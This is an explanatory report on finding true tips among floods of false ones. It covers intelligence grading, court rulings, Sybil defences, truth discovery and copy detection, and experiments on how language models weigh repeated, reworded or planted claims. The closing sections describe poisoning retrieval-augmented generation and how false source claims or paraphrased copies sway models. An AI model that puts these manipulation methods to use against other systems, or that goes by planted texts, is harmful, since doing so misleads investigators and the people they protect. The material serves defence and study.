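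That might be worth doing, because one of the threats is real. But the attacker has decided how the agency spends those 83 hours, and could send another thousand threats the next day. The agency could limit how far a sender's unsupported description can raise a tip's priority, or keep some reviewers on other kinds of tips. Either measure will sometimes delay the response to a frightened caller who is telling the truth but has no proof.

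### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence officers have long used a system called the Admiralty code to record how far they trust a report. It has been in wide use since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). An officer gives the source a letter and the content a number. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the grades:

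| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable, with a consistently good record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, but right in the past | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt, but right in the past | 4 | Doubtful: possible, with no other information on the subject |
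| E | Unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Under NATO doctrine, officers should grade a source's reliability and the information's credibility independently, because a source's honesty doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. In practice they tend to choose matching grades, such as A1 or B2, which made up 87% of the 695 ratings from one set of US Army exercises.

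On the A-to-F scale for source reliability, an anonymous tip gets an F. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces official guidance that an F means there is no record by which to judge the source, not necessarily that the source is untrustworthy. Software that converted the letters to a scale from one to six could wrongly rank a first-time caller below a source known to have lied. Most members of the public have never sent a tip before, so nearly all of them would get an F.

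The agency would then have to rely mostly on the number, but grades 2 to 5 depend largely on how well a tip fits what the agency already believes. In the Yorkshire Ripper inquiry, a tip naming Sutcliffe would have qualified for a 5 because it contradicted the tape that officers thought the killer had made. The hoaxer's later messages would have received a better grade because they agreed with his earlier ones. Only grade 1 requires independent sources, and a Sybil attacker can imitate those by using a different name for each message.

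*From Unreliable Sources* criticises the code because officers record the two grades without combining them or comparing the claim with rival explanations. The code therefore cannot show whether a B3 report deserves more belief than a C2. The essay also warns against relying on a source's record, because an adversary can send many true but trivial reports and then a single damaging lie. An adversary could use the same trick on a tip line that moved trusted senders to the front of the queue.

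Keeping the grades separate is still useful during a flood. If a tip scores badly because nobody knows the sender, a reviewer can try to identify them. If it scores badly because it contradicts the current theory, the reviewer may need to check the theory. With a single score like the FBI's, the reviewer can't tell which to do.

### What American courts have accepted

The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so judges have had to decide when police may act on an anonymous tip. A search warrant requires probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, a lower standard.

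The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) concerned a letter that reached the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, in May 1978. The writer claimed that Lance and Sue Gates sold drugs for a living, that Sue was about to drive to Florida, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive back with drugs in the trunk. A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight. Federal agents watched him arrive in Florida, go to a motel room in his wife's name and drive north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

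The Court was inclined to agree that the letter alone would not have been enough, because it gave no reason to think that the writer was honest or knew the facts. Lower courts had been treating honesty and knowledge as separate requirements. The Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, so that strong evidence of one could make up for weak evidence of the other. This approach is closer to Bayes' rule than the Admiralty code is.

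The majority relied heavily on the letter's predictions. An outsider could have found out where the couple lived, but their travel plans were harder to discover. The police had confirmed only legal acts before the search, and the Illinois Supreme Court thought that such innocent details could not support a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court was right to disagree, because a legal act is still evidence if drug dealers are more likely than other people to do it, as they are to fly to Florida and drive straight back.

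But the confirmed details mainly showed that the writer knew the couple's plans. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that a talkative neighbour or travel agent could have supplied them. A neighbour with a grudge could have added an invented claim about drugs to a true itinerary, and the travel predictions would still have come true. The writer also wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home, but the majority replied that informants do not have to be infallible.

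In 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Ginsburg (2000) wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that the tip alone did not justify stopping and frisking him. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt. The Court required the tip to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", and the caller had made no predictions that the police could use to test the caller's knowledge. A liar and an honest caller were equally likely to get the shirt right, so the match had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

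Florida asked the U.S. Supreme Court to make an exception for tips about guns because guns are dangerous. LexPlug's summary of *Florida v. J.L.* explains that the Court refused, partly because people could then harass others with false anonymous calls. The expected-value rule has the same weakness. The Court left open whether a greater danger, such as a report of someone carrying a bomb, might justify a search without evidence that the tip was reliable.

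The Court was more willing to trust an anonymous caller in *Prado Navarette v. California*, which it decided by five votes to four in 2014. In August 2008, a woman had called 911 to report that a pickup truck had run her off the road, and gave its number plate and location. Officers found the truck, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the officers had reasonable suspicion that the driver was drunk.

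The majority gave weight to the caller's claim that she saw the event and to how little time she had to invent a story. It also reasoned that a caller would be less likely to lie because the authorities can trace 911 calls and punish false ones, FindLaw reported.

In his dissent in *Prado Navarette v. California*, Scalia (2014) replied that everyone who saw the truck knew its location and number plate, and that anyone who wanted the police to stop it would have to give them those details. He added that tracing calls would deter only callers who knew about it. He also thought that five minutes of faultless driving was evidence that the driver was not drunk. If, for example, 30% of drunk drivers and 90% of sober ones could drive that well for five minutes, the odds that the driver was drunk would fall by two-thirds.

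Scalia had the better argument about the truck's location, which was no more evidence of the caller's honesty than the plaid shirt was in Miami. The majority had a good point about the risk of punishment, since people probably lie less when they think they could be caught. That would justify giving more weight to a traceable call than to an untraceable web form. But the risk of punishment would do little to deter a sender in another country who doesn't fear prosecution.

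These rulings concern what police may do to a person, so they would be a poor guide to which tips should be read. Even Scalia thought the 911 call was "surely enough to counsel observation of the truck". In the Gates case, a detective decided to pursue an unsupported letter and then corroborated it. If software had put uncorroborated tips at the bottom of the queue during a flood of false reports, he might never have seen the letter.

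### Details only a witness would know

Police often keep some facts about a crime secret so they can recognise a caller who was there. Suppose the killer used a blue rope. If a real witness would mention it with probability 0.8 and a liar would guess it with probability 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 80. If a newspaper has mentioned the rope and half of liars repeat it, the ratio falls to 1.6. The officers who believed the Ripper hoaxer were wrongly impressed by details that were not secret.

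The weight that unchecked details deserve is less clear. In Gates, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an explicit, detailed account from someone who claims to have seen the events deserves more weight, even if there is some doubt about their motives. *From Unreliable Sources* takes almost the opposite view. It argues that each extra detail is one more thing that has to be true, so a more elaborate story from a single source is less probable to begin with. The essay's example is "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who told German intelligence about mobile weapons factories in fantastic detail. American and German officials believed him partly because his account was so elaborate.

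The essay's warning is the safer guide when false reports flood in. A detail that the police can check is good evidence if it proves correct, because a liar who invents one risks being caught. Inventing details that nobody can check carries no such risk, and a language model can produce as many as the sender wants. A program that scored tips by vividness would have ranked Curveball's highly.

Someone who sends tips in bulk can guess even a well-kept secret. If each guess at a hidden detail has a one in 200 chance of being right, an attacker who sends 10,000 tips with varying guesses will get it right about 50 times. An investigator who sees only those 50 will think that each sender knows something only a witness could know. The same is true of predictions, since someone who sends thirty letters with thirty different travel dates may well get one right. To recognise a lucky guess, the investigator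 needs to find the wrong ones, which may already have been discarded.

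## Methods for finding true reports when most are false

Three tips can come close to identifying a culprit if they come from separate witnesses, but they prove almost nothing if one hoaxer sent them all. Computer scientists have developed methods for telling these cases apart, and others for narrowing down the answer when the cases can't be told apart. Most of these methods need something that a tip line lacks, such as a record of each source's earlier reports.

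### The cost of a false identity

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard it is to stop one actor from posing as many when no trusted authority verifies identities. He considered a network in which each computer learns about the others only from their messages. One defence is to make every newcomer do some work, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then create 100 identities in the time that member needs for one. But this limit holds only if everyone solves the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve puzzles one after another and register an unlimited number of identities.

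A tip line has to accept tips as they arrive, so it cannot test all its senders at once. Suppose a web form required the sender's device to complete a computation for each tip, and the computation took an old phone ten seconds. Running continuously, the phone could still send 8,640 tips a day, more than the FBI receives on average. A server 100 times as fast could send 864,000. The requirement would slow down someone who could otherwise send millions, but it would not stop a flood.

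Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

The remaining option is a trusted authority that gives each person exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the most commonly cited remedy and the only one that could stop the attack completely, but Douceur did not explain how the authority would ensure that nobody got two. A tip line that checked passports could come close to this, but it would lose everyone who will speak only anonymously. It would also do nothing about a protest flood, because its senders could all pass the check.

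Social networks can also use friendship links to detect fake accounts, which tend to have few links to real ones. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, improved several detection methods by first finding out how well some users resist friend requests from fakes. A tip line has no such links to analyse, and collecting them would require investigating the people who contact it.

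### Rating sources and claims together

A tip line might still learn which sources to believe even if it can't verify who they are. Truth discovery is a family of methods that jointly estimate how reliable sources are and whether their claims are true. Suppose three informants tell the police where four stolen cars are hidden.

| | Informant A | Informant B | Informant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | docks | docks | farm |
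| Car 2 | farm | quarry | farm |
| Car 3 | garage | garage | quarry |
| Car 4 | quarry | docks | farm |

In the first round, every informant has one vote. The docks win for car 1, the farm for car 2 and the garage for car 3, while car 4 is a three-way tie. Informant A agreed with all three winning answers, B with two and C with one, so their votes in the second round are worth 1, 0.67 and 0.33. A's answer for car 4, the quarry, now wins. The other answers stay the same, so the votes in the third round are worth 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The process repeats until the answers stop changing.

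More elaborate formulas can overrule a majority. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two of three sources list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, but truth discovery selects Hawaii because the third source has been more accurate about other politicians.

A coordinated group can turn the same process against honest sources. Suppose a hostile sender adds three informants who all say that every car is in a barn. The barn gets three votes for each car, and no other place gets more than two. After the first round, the liars have perfect scores and the honest informants have zero, so the honest ones have no influence in the second round. A simple count would have given the same wrong answers, but it would not have rated the liars as the police's best sources.

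Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, tested four established truth-discovery methods on online bookshops' records of who wrote which books. They added false sources for 100 books whose authors they knew. With one false source per book, the methods found the right authors for 53% to 58% of the books. With ten that all gave the same wrong author, the methods were right for only 1% to 23%. When the ten gave different wrong authors, accuracy did not fall.

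The methods generally failed once false sources matched or outnumbered the honest sources that gave the most common correct version of an answer. A typical book had only about four such honest sources. By the same rule, one or two false tips could outvote a lone witness.

Maguluri and colleagues' own system was right for 63% of the books however many false sources they added. It sorts sources into ranks using information from before the attack, and one report from the top rank outweighs any number from lower ranks. It ranked the bookshops by how many listings they had and whether they wrote authors' names in a standard format. That kept out newly invented shops, but a patient attacker could meet both criteria. On a tip line, the same system would put a first-time witness in the bottom rank with the fakes.

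Truth discovery also reveals little about the reliability of people who report only once. Li and colleagues note that it may be unable to rate sources that provide only one or two pieces of information, even though such sources often supply much of the data. The difficulty is greatest in a crisis, when few observers can report at first and nothing may be known about them, as Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues point out in *VERA* (2016). A police force could reasonably use truth discovery to compare companies or agencies that send it thousands of reports, if it later learns which reports were right, but it has no such record for a neighbour who calls about a murder.

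### Looking for shared mistakes

Another approach is to work out which sources are copying and give their agreement less weight. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful people often give the same right answer, but they rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both used the same source.

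For their test on book listings, Dong and colleagues initially assumed that an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources would then give the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.0004. If one copied from the other, the probability would be about 0.16. A shared mistake is therefore about 400 times as likely if there is copying. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely, and each disagreement cuts the odds of copying by a factor of five.

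The method then reduces the copiers' votes. If copying is certain, the original source counts as 1, the first copy as 0.2, the second as 0.04 and so on. The total never exceeds 1.25, however many copies there are.

Dong and colleagues illustrated this with five sources that listed the employers of five computer scientists. One source was right about everyone, but two others had copied a third, and a simple vote chose the wrong employer for three of the scientists. The method at first gave an 87% probability of copying between the two independent sources, because they agreed on three answers. Once it rated those answers as likely to be true, the probability fell to 18%, while the two copiers still shared mistakes with the source they had copied. The method then chose the right employer for four scientists, and for all five when it also took each source's accuracy into account.

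Simple voting on real listings from 877 online bookshops found the right authors for 71% of a sample of 100 books. Copy detection raised this to 83%, and also accounting for the shops' accuracy raised it to 87%. These shops were mostly careless rather than hostile, so Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsifiers against 25 other sources. A thousand falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not change any answers, but about 500 could if they copied 80% of their answers and picked the rest at random. Six were enough if they copied half. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything except the target.

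An attacker can therefore defeat copy detection by varying the false reports. The method also needs many answers from each source. If two people each send a single tip, and both name Harris, the owner of a white van, as a hit-and-run driver, the police have only one shared answer and don't know whether it is wrong.

Mistakes in minor details may help identify tips that share a source. If 40 tips place a van outside a bakery that closed last year, the senders probably got that detail from the same source. That source might be a newspaper, so the mistake would be a reason to question the senders but wouldn't prove they were lying.

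### Guarantees when honest people are a minority

These methods look for signs that an attacker has left by mistake. If most sources are hostile and make no mistakes, no method can guarantee a good result from the reports alone. Even if half of the sources are honest, the other half can tell an equally consistent story about a different suspect, and nothing in the reports will show which story is true.

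Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a small number of trusted judgements can be enough to identify reliable ratings when most raters are unreliable. In their setting, a manager wants to pick the best items from a large collection and assigns each rater some items at random. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their ratings form one large cluster, and hostile raters can form only a limited number of clusters of the same size. If a tenth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most ten such clusters in total. The manager then rates a few random items personally and chooses the cluster that best matches those ratings.

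The number of items each person must rate depends on the share of reliable raters and the accuracy the manager wants, but it does not grow with the size of the collection when there are as many raters as items. Suppose 10% of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best 10% of the items, and their average quality may fall short by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the formula's unstated constants were about 1, the manager would still need to rate about 7,000 items and each rater about 100 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, but the guarantee is clearly impractical.

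It is even less practical when real tips are very rare. The Utah auditor's staff kept about one complaint in 2,400. On the same assumptions, they would have had to judge at least 240,000 complaints themselves, 20 times as many as they received.

The method's assumptions also don't fit tip senders, who choose what to report and usually report only once. The assumptions fit people who review tips much better. A group of newsrooms could send random tips to outside volunteers and have editors check a sample. This could work even if some volunteers secretly worked for the hostile sender. The editors should rate their sample after the volunteers have finished, as the manager does in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, so that hostile volunteers cannot adapt to the editors' choices.

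*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a different approach, which returns a short list of possible answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Imagine that 1,000 people report where they saw a missing boy and only 100 are honest. If the honest sightings cluster around one place, false ones near it will shift the estimate only slightly. False sightings elsewhere can mislead the police only if they also form a cluster. An attacker with 900 false reports can make at most nine clusters as large as the honest one, so the police would have about ten places to search.

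A few verified reports can then show which place is right. The number needed grows very slowly with the length of the list, so one or two sightings confirmed by a shop's camera might be enough to choose among ten places.

This is the most useful of these results for a flood, because the list still includes the true answer even when false reports outnumber honest ones nine to one. But the method needs many honest people who describe the same thing and make independent errors. If only one of the 1,000 people has seen the boy, there is no cluster of honest reports, and the list could be as long as the queue. The police also have to guess what share of the reports is honest. If they assume 10% and the true figure is 2%, the real location could be missing from the list.

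The answers on the list may also be rough. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so choosing from them with trusted data still left large errors. In the search for the boy, even the best location on the list could be several kilometres off.

### Saboteurs in two contests

Two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, show how people cope with false reports. On 5 December 2009, DARPA put up ten red balloons at undisclosed public sites across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in just under nine hours, even though rivals sent it false sightings. Galen Pickard of the MIT team told MIT News that the rivals later said they "had fun spamming us with false information".

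Pickard thought that about half of the sightings contained inaccurate data. The true share was probably much higher, since *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (2011) reports more than 200 sightings, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. The team had no time to build sorting software, so people sorted them by looking for inconsistencies.

The most useful clue was how people described a place. Those who had seen a real balloon gave an address, a crossroads or a nearby landmark, so their reports differed a little, while false reports of one location tended to be identical. The team also compared each sender's internet address with the reported location and rejected a sighting in Florida that had come from the Los Angeles area. DARPA had not announced that each balloon would have a banner and an attendant, and most of the faked photographs showed neither. Scientific American reported that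 one fake was DARPA's publicity picture, altered to show the balloon over Brown University in Rhode Island.

A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute tried to speak to everyone who reported a balloon, because it thought lying is harder in conversation. When it couldn't reach someone, it called businesses near the reported balloon, some of which refused to help. The team found nine balloons but had no record of anyone reporting the tenth, in Katy, Texas, so better checking would not have helped it win.

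These results are encouraging, but reports of balloons are much easier to verify than reports of crimes. The balloons stayed in public places all day, many people saw them, and an attendant at each one could confirm it with a certificate. Teams that sent someone to check usually had an answer within two hours. A detective who receives a tip about a ten-year-old killing can't check it by sending an observer.

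Sabotage was much more effective in DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, which offered $50,000 for reassembling shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego, put the pieces on an online board and let anyone move them. Volunteers solved the first three of five puzzles in four days. Members of a rival team then attacked the fourth. It had taken 342 people 38 hours and 39,299 moves to get that far, and one attacker undid most of their work in 55 minutes with 416 moves.

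The San Diego team restored a saved copy and banned the accounts responsible, but the attackers came back under other names. There were probably only two of them, using eight logins. After one small attack, 16 volunteers repaired nearly all the damage in just over three minutes, but together they put in about eight times the attacker's effort. No new volunteers joined after the attacks, and those who remained took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks. The team never finished the fourth puzzle and came sixth.

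People who send tips cannot delete one another's messages, so a tip line is less fragile than the puzzle board. It still depends on the public's willingness to take part, and witnesses may not call a line they have heard is full of hoaxes. Saved copies matter for tips too, because reviewers who find they followed a false lead may need to reconsider tips they rejected.

### What defences cost honest witnesses

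A tip line could use many of the checks that the balloon teams used to reject false sightings, but each would make it harder for some real witnesses to be heard. The balloon teams did not have to protect anyone who was afraid to be identified.

Grouping similar tips saves reviewers time, and counting each group once keeps a claim from gaining weight through repetition. But ten people who independently saw the same car would count no more than one hoaxer, and reviewers might miss the one tip that mentions a child in the back seat. Reviewers therefore need to see any signs that the tips in a group came from separate people, as well as any new details.

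Software that matches wording can recognise crude repetition, like the repetition that exposed Operation Overload's emails. But a language model could easily produce 500 versions of one false tip, some giving an address, some a crossroads and some a landmark, as real balloon spotters did. Software that groups tips by meaning would still put these versions together, but the group would also include honest reports of the same event.

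Filtering out reports because they are too similar can backfire. In an experiment in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), hospitals jointly trained a model by sending in updates, and fake participants tried to spoil it. A check that ignored participants whose updates were too alike worked against identical fakes even when they made up 60% of all participants. But when each fake added its own random noise, the fakes became less alike than the honest hospitals. The experiment did not involve text, but honest reports of one car crash will also resemble one another because they describe the same road and the same car. A similarity filter could therefore reject them and keep paraphrased fakes.

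Grouping helps even less against a sender who makes a different false claim in every tip. Maguluri and colleagues found that varied lies did not make truth discovery less accurate, because no single lie gained much support. But varied lies are a problem for a tip line, because 10,000 different accusations form 10,000 groups and somebody has to read them all.

A limit on tips from each phone number or internet address would slow down a careless sender, but if the limit were ten a day, someone with 1,000 addresses could still send 10,000 tips a day. The limit could also block real tips, because everyone in a women's refuge or a public library may share one address, and the eleventh person to send a tip that day would be turned away. It would be safer to accept the extra tips and put them in a separate queue, with a way for reviewers to spot threats to life, though the delay could still be serious.

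Callbacks make it harder for a hostile sender to invent witnesses, because each false identity needs a working number and someone to answer it. Douceur's point about timing applies here. If five officers call five supposed witnesses at the same moment, a lone hoaxer can answer only one call. The test is weaker now that software can hold a conversation in a convincing voice, and it never worked against a group of hoaxers.

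Callbacks also take a lot of staff time, about 167 hours for 1,000 ten-minute calls. They can endanger witnesses too, since a woman who reports her husband may be sitting beside him when the phone rings. A gang member may not dare to leave a number at all. An agency could instead give each sender a random code for returning to the website to answer questions anonymously. Many witnesses would never come back, so reviewers should not treat silence as evidence of a lie.

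Asking for details that the police can check can make honest people look unreliable. Someone who overheard a confession may know the killer's name but nothing about the weapon, and a frightened witness may remember very little. Details can also identify the sender, for example if only three people were in the room. The question itself can reveal evidence, since hoaxers can learn from a form asking for the colour of the rope that there was a rope. An open question about what the person saw or heard avoids this, and making it optional lets people with partial knowledge send what they have.

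A separate queue for known sources could help reviewers get to reports from schools, hospitals and other police forces quickly during a flood. On the hypothetical day when the FBI receives 47,300 tips, it has 45 reviewers who each read 96. If 480 of the tips come from known sources, five reviewers can read them all. The other 40 can read 3,840 of the remaining 46,820, so the chance that a first-time sender's tip is read that day falls from about 9.1% to 8.2%.

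That is a small loss for a large gain, as long as the agency limits how many reviewers it moves to the known queue. If the known sources sent 3,840 tips and the agency read them all first, only five reviewers would be left for everyone else, and a first-time sender's chance would fall to about 1%. The agency could then miss the only report from somebody who was there. Known sources such as hospitals can also make mistakes or lose control of their accounts, so reviewers would still have to judge what each tip says.

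## Experiments on how language models weigh repeated and planted claims

Copy detection and truth discovery discount repeated claims because their designers built in a rule for it. A language model that reads tips has only the tendencies learned in training, which vary widely between models. Researchers measure these tendencies by giving a model a question and several short documents, then changing how many documents agree, or the documents' wording, order or stated source.

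In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models two paragraphs that answered a disputed question in opposite ways and recorded which one the model's answer followed. They also asked the models directly which paragraphs were persuasive, but the replies bore little relation to which paragraphs the answers followed. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found the same problem with sets of about nine documents. When asked to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing. A reviewer will therefore learn little by asking a model why it ranked a tip highly. A better test is to delete a sentence from the tip and have the model score it again.

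### Copies of one report

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested how repeated reports affect a model's judgment, which a contest between two paragraphs can't show. They used 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check against its own knowledge. Each model saw a claim with one report, three identical reports from different invented outlets, or three reports in different words, and then said whether the claim was true. Another version included a note that the three identical reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

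| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which may be chance, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A sender trying to mislead that model would do better to reword each message than to paste the same text.

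The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no way to tell the two apart. "Unsure" would have been a sensible answer throughout. When Metales and colleagues allowed that answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for 89% of the false claims after one report, 41% after three copies and none after three rewordings.

All four models were old by the time of this test, and some newer ones are better at distinguishing repeated reports from independent confirmation. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional disputes in which the text made clear who had observed something and who had only passed on a report. They measured how many percentage points a model's choices moved towards a claim when the same report appeared twice, when a second messenger relayed that report, and when the second messenger relayed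 a separate observation.

| Model | Report repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |

GPT-5.4 responded strongly to a separate observation and hardly at all to a repeat. Repetition lowered GPT-6 Sol's support for a claim but raised Claude Opus 4.7's. These results are encouraging for the newer models, but the scenarios included the source of each report, which anonymous tips lack.

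The order of the documents can matter as much as their content. In the same experiments, Qwen3.5-27B was 44 points less likely to choose a claim when it came first, while InternVL3.5-14B was 39 points more likely. GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect. An agency can check its model by shuffling a batch of tips and seeing whether the scores change. If they do, a tip's priority depends partly on what arrived just before it.

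The effect of repetition is harder to separate from the effect of good argument when the documents come from the real web. Naphade gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer on 70% to 77% of questions, compared with 63% to 68% for documents that made different points. When the paraphrases succeeded, it took about two of them on average, slightly more than with the different documents. In this experiment, a sender with one argument and a paraphrasing tool would lose very little, though the results don't show that repetition always persuades better than variety.

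### Telling a model that reports share a source

Telling a model which reports are copies may not fix the problem. In Metales and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note about the wire story, while Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. Gemini had accepted 64% of the claims based on one report, so it should have accepted about 64% when given three copies of that report. Instead it rejected every claim, true or false. On a tip line, a model that reacted this way would discard a true sighting because neighbours had shared it online and forwarded it to the police.

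*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured the size of such errors with puzzles that have an exact answer. Two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. A source's three reports repeated one judgement in some puzzles, made independent errors in others, and were partly dependent in the rest. The models received all of this, including the numbers, and had to state a probability.

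Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the right answer in all but three of their 5,952 attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave a report that appeared three times the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. If the chance of "yes" starts at 50%, the first report should raise it to 65% and the two repeats should add nothing, but Haiku's weighting would raise it to about 86%.

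Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This almost eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were pure repeats, but it made the two strongest models worse when a source's reports were independent, because they obeyed and ignored good evidence. Their average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, about a third of the error that even a perfect forecaster would make on these puzzles. An instruction to "count each source once" could do similar harm if three nurses from one hospital had each seen something different.

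A model can also recognise the better source without relying on it. In Zhang and colleagues' disputes, one witness had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. GPT-5.4 always identified the better witness, but swapping the two records moved its choices by only 6 points, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Sol. For Qwen3.5-27B, the swap moved choices by 1 point at first, 26 when the prompt restated the facts, and 64 when it also organised them by source and added a rule for weighing them. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below 1 point with every prompt. An agency therefore has to test its instructions on the model it uses, and test them again whenever it changes the model.

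The agency also has to supply the information about sources. Kawada and Kellis found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) that a claimed source changed the weight models gave to a message even when nothing in the text confirmed the claim. A sender could therefore get a model to give a tip more weight by falsely writing "I am a nurse at the hospital."

### Grouping copies before the model reads them

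Since instructions are unreliable, software can group the copies before the model sees them, because layout alone has a large effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting tables of facts, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models tended to follow the agency. Printing the user's table a second time under the same account shifted them towards the user by an average of 30 percentage points. When two accounts each had their own copy of the table, the shift was 34 points. When a single table named both accounts, the shift was only 6 points, although the claim had the same number of supporters.

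In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found the same effect when they showed four small models an identical 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised its influence by 10 to 33 points. Merging records from four separate sources lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. Merging tips from real witnesses can therefore reduce their influence about as much as failing to group a hoaxer's tips can increase the hoaxer's.

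Metales and colleagues tested grouping on 15,084 real news articles to which they had added invented claims. Their software linked reports that seemed to be copies and showed the model only the earliest from each group. Grouping cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewritten copies and 34% for rewrites with invented details. It also cut the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

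The remaining errors would matter more in a flood. Their basic detector, which compares wording, found 92% of lightly edited copies. If an attacker sends ten such copies, the detector has a 57% chance of missing at least one, which then looks like a second source. With 100 copies, a miss is almost certain. Attackers therefore benefit from sending more copies under any rule that raises a tip's priority only after it appears to have two sources.

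The same detector found none of the copies that language models had rewritten. The researchers caught most of those by checking whether a report added any new names, dates, figures or quotations. This test wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent news reports, but it would be less safe for tips because it treats a report with no names or figures as a copy, and a frightened person's two-sentence message may contain neither. The test also caught only 17% of the reports that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

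Better software can't remove this problem entirely. Liu and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the true groups from the text if different situations could have produced the same text. For example, one careful hoaxer might send the same ten messages that ten strangers would. An agency needs information beyond the text, such as a callback, to tell these cases apart.

### Planted texts among real ones

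Many systems search a database for relevant texts and add them to the model's input before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A detective might ask where a missing man's car was last seen, and the software would find ten tips about the car and write an answer from them. Planted tips can put false information in that answer, a problem researchers call poisoned retrieval. Even one bad tip can make the answer wrong when the model reads all ten together.

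Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different text or small group of texts, so a planted text can't affect how the model reads the others. In one version, the software then counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. The model writes its final answer from those keywords without seeing the texts again.

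Suppose seven of the ten tips are honest and three are planted. If the model reads each tip alone, and all seven honest ones place the car at the station, the station gets seven votes. The attacker controls only three votes, so the airport can get no more than three. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which is why Xiang and colleagues can offer a guarantee as well as good test results.

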